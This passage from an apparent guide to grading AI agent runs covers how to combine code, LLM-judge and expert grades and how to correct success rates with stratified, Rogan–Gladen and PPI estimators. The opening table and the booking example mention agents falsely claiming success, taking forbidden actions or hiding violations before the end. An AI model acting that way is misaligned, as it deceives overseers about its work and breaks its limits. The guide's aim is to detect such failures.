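In the table below, the golden output is a complete end state. The judge reads the transcript without any golden information, and the experts see both the transcript and the end state. "Yes" means the grader handles the behaviour correctly, which in the first row means it passes the run. The judge's entries for forbidden actions, side effects and false claims come from the measurements above, while most of the other entries follow from what each grader can see.

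| Behaviour | Exact match | Token F1 | Golden output | Reworded prompts | LLM judge | Expert sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded right answer | No: requires the same text | Partly: extra words and synonyms lower the score | Yes: the end state is the same | Yes: the end state is the same | Yes: can recognise the same meaning | Yes: can recognise the same meaning |
| Wrong value | Yes: the text differs | Often no: most words still match | Yes: the stored value differs | Yes: the stored value differs | Partly: may not know the right value | Yes, if they check the records |
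| Forbidden action | No: sees only the answer | No: sees only the answer | Yes: the state has changed | Yes, and may show which wordings trigger it | Often no: the conversation looks successful | Yes, if the policy is clear to them |
| Violation undone before the end | No: sees only the answer | No: sees only the answer | No: the final state is correct | Only if a wording leaves it in place | Possibly: the steps are in the transcript | Yes, if the rubric covers the path |
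| Side effect | No: sees only the answer | No: sees only the answer | Yes, if it compares the whole state | Yes, if it compares the whole state | Poorly: false alarms swamp the real cases | Yes, with a list of changes |
| Lucky guess | No: the answer matches | No: the answer matches | No: the end state matches | Sometimes: the luck may run out on another run | Possibly, if asked about a specific missing step | Yes, if they look for missing steps |
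| False claim of success | No: can't check the claim | No: can't check the claim | Fails the run but doesn't reveal the claim | Fails the run but doesn't reveal the claim | Poorly: confident wording raises its rating | Yes: can compare the claim with the end state |
| Poor quality | No: compares only text | No: compares only text | No: a correct result can be badly made | No: repeats the same check | Partly: can apply a rubric but needs checking against people | Yes: maintainers reject patches that pass tests, though their standards vary |
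| Rare failure | Only if it changes the answer | Only if it changes enough words | Yes, if a task triggers it, since it grades every run | More likely: more runs and wordings | Partly: can read every run but misses many failures | Often no: 50 runs have a 39% chance of including a 1-in-100 failure |
| Dependence on wording | No: tests one wording | No: tests one wording | No: tests one wording | Yes, if runs are repeated to rule out chance | No: sees one wording per run | Rarely: sees few wordings of the same task |

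## Combining the grades into one estimate

A team that has graded its runs with code, an LLM judge and experts usually wants to report one success rate. Averaging the scores is simple, but the result has no clear meaning. Suppose the booking agent reports that it booked the Denver flight when it didn't. The end-state check gives the run 0, a judge that relies on the closing message gives it 1, and token F1 gives the message 0.9 because it resembles the golden answer. The average is 0.63, even though the booking failed.

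Averaging doesn't remove errors either, because two graders' errors cancel only if they are equal and opposite. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 runs and succeeds in 490 (49%). Code passes 450 of the successes and 150 of the 510 failures, for a reported rate of 60%. An LLM judge passes 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, for a rate of 54%. The average is 57%, which is 8 points too high. If the true success rate were 80% and the graders' error rates stayed the same, the average would be 78%, which is too low, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct it.

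### Requiring every grader to pass

A stricter rule counts a run as a success only if every grader passes it. This is right when the graders check different requirements. If the agent must both make the correct booking and verify the customer's identity, doing well on one shouldn't make up for failing the other. Anthropic's engineers also mention hybrid rules, which could require both of these checks to pass and combine softer qualities, such as tone, in a weighted score.

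Each required grader adds its own false fails. If ten graders each wrongly fail 5% of the runs that meet their requirement, and their errors are independent, a perfect agent passes all ten only about 60% of the time.

When two graders judge the same thing, requiring both to pass reduces false passes but increases false fails:

| Rule | Successes passed, of 490 | Failures passed, of 510 | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Reported success |
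|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 450 | 150 | 8% | 29% | 60% |
| Judge alone | 441 | 102 | 10% | 20% | 54% |
| Both pass, independent errors | 405 | 30 | 17% | 6% | 44% |
| Both pass, shared false passes | 405 | 75 | 17% | 15% | 48% |
| Either passes, independent errors | 486 | 222 | 1% | 44% | 71% |

With independent errors, the judge passes only 30 of the 150 failures that code passed. But some failures can mislead both graders, for example when the golden output is wrong and the judge consults it too. In the fourth row, the judge passes 75 of the 150, so the second grader removes half of code's false passes instead of four-fifths. In general, if the two false-pass rates are a and b,

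false-pass rate when both must pass = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where r is the correlation between the graders' verdicts on failed runs. It is about 0.48 in the fourth row. That row's reported rate is closest to the truth only because its errors nearly cancel.

Reporting a separate rate for each requirement avoids choosing a rule for combining the grades, and it shows developers what to fix. But readers can't work out the overall success rate from the separate ones. If 80% of runs book the right flight and 80% follow the policy, the share that do both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The team should also count the runs that do both and report that share.

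### Correcting the automated rate with expert labels

None of these rules reliably gives the true rate. Expert labels can correct the result of any of them, as long as the experts grade against the definition of success that the team wants to report.

In practice, the team doesn't know that 490 runs succeeded. It knows that code passed 600 of the 1,000. Experts then check 100 randomly chosen passes and 100 randomly chosen fails, and find 75 and 10 true successes. Weighting each group by its share of the runs gives the stratified correction:

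corrected rate = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 49%

standard error = √(0.6² × 0.75 × 0.25/100 + 0.4² × 0.10 × 0.90/100) = 2.9 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 55%, so it excludes the uncorrected 60%. If the experts had graded 200 runs drawn at random from all 1,000, without using the code's grades, the standard error would have been 3.5 points. Matching the stratified estimate's standard error of 2.9 points would have taken about 305 reviews. The 2.9 points cover only the uncertainty in the experts' findings. The code's 60% pass rate would also vary in another 1,000 runs, which raises the standard error for the agent's long-run success rate to 3.0 points.

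Checking only the fails can only raise the score. Here it would add the 4% of runs that code wrongly failed and give 64%, which is further from the truth than the original 60%. Published audits often check only fails. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and judged that 10.7% had succeeded and another 4.7% came from broken tasks. They acknowledge that their sample can't show how many passes were wrong. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) has a better reason to concentrate on fails, because it first checked every run that the OSWorld-Verified tests had passed and found no false passes.

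Some runs can't be graded. Dong and colleagues could not grade 3.3% of theirs from the published evidence. A team can calculate the corrected rate twice, once counting these runs as successes and once as failures, and report both rates. With 4 unclear runs among the 100 reviewed fails, the two rates would differ by 1.6 points.

### The Rogan–Gladen formula

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Their formula reverses the earlier relation between the true and reported rates:

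true rate = (reported rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

To use it here, the team first weights the experts' findings, as with any stratified sample. The 600 passes contain about 450 successes and 150 failures, and the 400 fails contain about 40 successes and 360 failures. The false-pass rate is therefore 150 out of 510 failures, or 29.4%, and the false-fail rate is 40 out of 490 successes, or 8.2%.

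true rate = (0.600 − 0.294) / (1 − 0.294 − 0.082) = 0.306/0.624 = 49%

The answer matches the stratified correction because both use the same labels, so the match isn't evidence that either is correct. Without the weights, the formula would give 57.5% and remove less than a quarter of the error.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a grader better than chance. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. With a J of 0.624, a one-point error becomes 1.6 points. For the GPT-4.1-mini judge that passed 92% of failed customer-service runs and failed 3% of successful ones, the same error would become about 20 points.

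### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't need the two error rates. Experts grade a simple random sample, and the team adds their average disagreement with the automated grader to the automated rate:

estimate = automated rate on all runs + average of (expert grade − automated grade) in the sample

Suppose the experts grade 200 random runs. Code passed 120 of these, but the experts judge 30 of them to be failures. Code failed the other 80, but the experts judge 8 of them to be successes. The expert grade minus the code grade is −1 for the 30 false passes, +1 for the 8 false fails and 0 for the rest, so it averages −22/200, or −11 points. Adding this to code's 60% pass rate gives an estimate of 49%. The experts' sample contributes a standard error of 3.0 points.

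PPI works even if the grader is inaccurate or makes more errors on some tasks than others. But it requires that the experts grade correctly, that they grade a random sample of the runs in question, and that nobody used their grades to tune the grader.

A refinement called PPI++ lets the team choose how much to rely on the automated grader:

estimate = expert rate in the sample + λ × (automated rate on all runs − automated rate in the sample)

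Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the automated grader. In the example, 75% of passes and 10% of fails were true successes, so the best λ is the difference, 0.65, which lowers the standard error to 2.7 points. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that for pass-or-fail grades and large samples, no standard method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. They also prove that when the labelled cases are a separate random set, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than ordinary PPI unless the grader is perfect.

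### When correction saves expert time

The Rogan–Gladen estimate can be less precise than an estimate that ignores the automated grader. Suppose experts grade 200 random runs outside the 1,000, and the team uses those labels only to estimate the automated grader's error rates. The standard error is then 4.9 points, compared with 3.5 if the team reports the success rate among the 200. The formula doesn't use that success rate, which is the most direct evidence available.

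*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out when the formula gives a more precise estimate than expert grades alone. If the automated grader has judged a very large number of runs and its two error rates are equal, both rates must be below about 15% for the formula to be more precise, even at a true success rate of 50%, the most favourable case. With error rates of 10%, the formula is more precise for true success rates between 17% and 83%.

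Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' replies. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on human votes alone. The correction still removed the bias. In repeated tests with human votes for 10% of the comparisons, its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to improve precision.

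Chen and colleagues used newer Chatbot Arena data and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, again with human votes for 10% of the comparisons. For some combinations of judge and models, the intervals from uncorrected verdicts missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals from PPI++ contained it about as often as they should and were 27–30 points wide on average. Those from Rogan–Gladen were 76–96 points wide, too wide to be of much use. Each test had only 41 to 49 human votes, but those votes alone would give an interval roughly 23–26 points wide, so even the best correction saved no human work with judges this poor.

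A team can estimate the saving in advance from the squared correlation between automated and expert grades. If there are many more automated grades than expert ones, a squared correlation of 0.4 makes each expert label worth about 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.7, labels. At 0.2, each is worth only 1.25. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The code in the example, at 0.41, barely meets his recommendation. His software does not correct a score with fewer than 15 human labels.

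Judge scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. For scores on a scale, Arawjo found that tests on raw judge scores were most likely to report a false difference when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

### Reusing a correction for another agent

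Expert labels are expensive, so it is tempting to reuse them. Suppose code passes 70% of a new agent's runs, and the team corrects this with the old agent's labels:

| Method | What must be the same for both agents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified correction | 75% of passes and 10% of fails are true successes | 55.5% |
| PPI | Expert grades average 11 points below code's | 59% |
| Rogan–Gladen | False-pass rate of 29.4%, false-fail rate of 8.2% | 65% |

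Lee and colleagues show that the first two methods become biased when the true success rate changes, even if the grader's error rates stay the same. For example, the 75% is code's precision (the share of the answers it passes that are correct), which rises with the agent's success rate. Rogan–Gladen remains correct when the success rate changes, which is the main argument for it even though its estimates vary more. But it requires the grader's error rates to be the same for both agents.

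Suppose two agents both truly succeed on 50% of tasks. The code grader wrongly passes 5% of each agent's failures, but it wrongly fails 30% of the first agent's successes and 10% of the second's, perhaps because the first answers in longer sentences. The agents therefore score 37.5% and 47.5%. If the team corrects both scores using the average false-fail rate of 20%, it gets 43.3% and 56.7%, which widens the false gap from 10 points to about 13.

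Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. He compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge:

| Method | Biology (true lead 4.8) | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
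| Rogan–Gladen, one set of labels for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction put the weaker model 33 points ahead. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Even PPI++ exaggerated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value. These were exam answers, not agent runs, but an agent's transcript contains at least as many irrelevant features that could affect a judge's grade.

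Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference between the two values, and the error rates behind them. The error rates matter because two agents with the same J and the same true success rate can still get different scores. Suppose a grader has a false-pass rate of 5% and a false-fail rate of 25% for one agent, and rates of 25% and 5% for another. J is 0.70 for both, but if both truly succeed half the time, the first scores 40% and the second 60%.

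A grader's error rates may also change when the software around a model changes. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on 165 web tasks in four settings, varying the step limit and whether the agent received written guidance. Human reviewers found 9 to 14 successes per setting among the runs graded as failures, which gives false-fail rates from 15.5% to 24.6%. Without guidance, raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps seemed to lower the success rate from 29.7% to 26.1%, but after the review the rates were 35.2% and 34.5%. A developer who trusted the raw scores might have blamed the extra steps for a loss that almost disappeared after review. Each setting had only about 60 successes, so the variation in false-fail rates could be chance. Gan and colleagues reviewed no passes, so any false passes remain in all four scores.

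### Correcting LongDS-Bench's scores

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an audit that can be used to correct a real benchmark's scores. The benchmark has 68 tasks, each a long series of data-analysis requests, with 2,225 requests in total. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compares each of the agents' answers with a reference. Three annotators then graded 450 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They rejected 22 answers that the judge had marked correct and accepted 9 that it had marked incorrect. The paper's text gives 225 answers in each group, but its table adds up to 229 marked correct and 221 marked incorrect. With either count, the annotators disagreed with the judge on about 10% of the answers it had marked correct and 4% of those it had marked incorrect.

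The judge's scores for the five models average 41.0%. With the counts from the table, the corrected average is 0.410 × 207/229 + 0.590 × 9/221 = 39.5%. The audit contributes a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the judge was probably slightly lenient overall, but it may not have been.

Correcting the scores of individual models is harder. The judge's pass rates are 48.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 32.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a gap of 16.5 points. The stratified correction shrinks the gap to 14 points because it assumes that the annotators would overturn the same share of passes for both models. Rogan–Gladen, with error rates estimated from all five models, widens it to 19 points. Gemini stays ahead under both methods, but the size of its lead depends on which assumption is right.

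The audit included 90 answers from each model, so a separate table of verdicts for each one could help settle this. Xu and colleagues report agreement for each annotator but not for each model. A table would be especially useful for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because it was the judge and graded its own answers.

### Several runs of one task

The standard errors so far assume independent runs. Suppose instead that the 1,000 runs are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and verdicts on the same task have a correlation of 0.6. By the earlier formula for repeated runs, they estimate performance on new tasks about as precisely as 156 independent runs would. The standard error of code's 60% rises from 1.5 points to 3.9, before any allowance for grading errors. Further runs of the same tasks would barely reduce it.

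A cluster bootstrap takes this into account:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the runs and expert labels of each task drawn.
2. Recalculate the corrected rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

LongDS-Bench uses such a method. GPT-5.4 scored 43.5%, with an interval from 36% to 51%. Treating the 2,225 answers as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 41% to 46%. If the error rates come from a separate set of labels, they need resampling too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from scientific reviews are similar, then applies a Rogan–Gladen correction to the verdicts. It resamples whole papers, because pairs from one paper are related, and redraws GPT-5.4's error rates each time.

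The bootstrap is less reliable with few tasks, and Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. A team with 30 tasks should treat its interval as a rough guide and add tasks if possible.

### When the expert labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the expert's grade as the truth. *AgentRewardBench*, the web-agent study discussed earlier, measured its graders against expert labels. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert checked 30 of the runs labelled successful and judged that 8 had failed. In one, the agent had to find an item whose image was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a mobile screenshot. The sample is small and the second expert could also be wrong, but an error rate this high would change the measured precision of every grader in *AgentRewardBench*.

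Experts' errors distort a success rate more when most of them go in the same direction. If the experts behind the 49% estimate wrongly pass 5% of failures and wrongly fail 5% of successes, the true rate is 48.9%, so the errors almost cancel. If they wrongly pass 10% of failures and never fail a success, the true rate is 43.3%. The standard error doesn't include this bias, and reviewing more runs in the same way won't reduce it.

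A panel can regrade some of the runs more carefully, using the full transcript and end state, to estimate the experts' own error rates. Ilia and Aziz use a statistical model that treats the correctness of each answer as unknown and estimates it together with every grader's error rates, including the human annotators'. This makes better use of disagreements than assuming one grader is right, but it can't detect a mistake that all the graders share.

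### Dividing the review budget

An equal split between passes and fails is rarely the most precise. To estimate the success rate, the number of reviews in each group should be proportional to

share of all runs × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of true successes in the group. In the example, this gives 0.6 × 0.433 for passes and 0.4 × 0.3 for fails, so the experts should review 137 passes and 63 fails. The standard error falls from 2.9 points to 2.7.

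A second automated grader helps much more. Instead of combining its verdicts with code's into one pass or fail, the team can sort the runs into four groups. With independent errors, the code and the judge from the first table would produce these:

| Code | Judge | Runs | True successes | Reviews, best division of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 435 | 93% | 82 |
| Pass | Fail | 165 | 27% | 55 |
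| Fail | Pass | 108 | 33% | 38 |
| Fail | Fail | 292 | 1% | 25 |

The standard error is now 1.9 points, with the same 200 reviews. The graders disagree on 27% of the runs, but those runs get 46% of the reviews because their outcome is hardest to predict. The runs where the graders agree still need some reviews, because only reviews would reveal the errors that both graders make. If the graders share many errors, the gain is smaller.

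The team doesn't know the share of true successes in each group beforehand, so it can review about 20 runs from each group first and use the results to divide the remaining reviews among the groups. Lee and colleagues propose a similar pilot for the Rogan–Gladen estimator, but their rule sets how many true successes and true failures to label. That is hard to follow with agent runs, because nobody knows which runs succeeded until an expert has reviewed them.

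Having a second expert regrade some runs shows the team how often its experts disagree, and it reduces precision only slightly. If 40 of the 200 reviews in the original equal split go to regrading, the standard error rises from 2.9 to 3.2 points.

Comparing agents takes far more reviews than measuring one, because each agent needs its own labels. Suppose two agents like the one in the example each get 100 reviews, split equally between passes and fails. The difference between their corrected rates then has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a gap of less than about 11 points could be due to chance. Sorting the runs into four groups would reduce that threshold to about 7 points.
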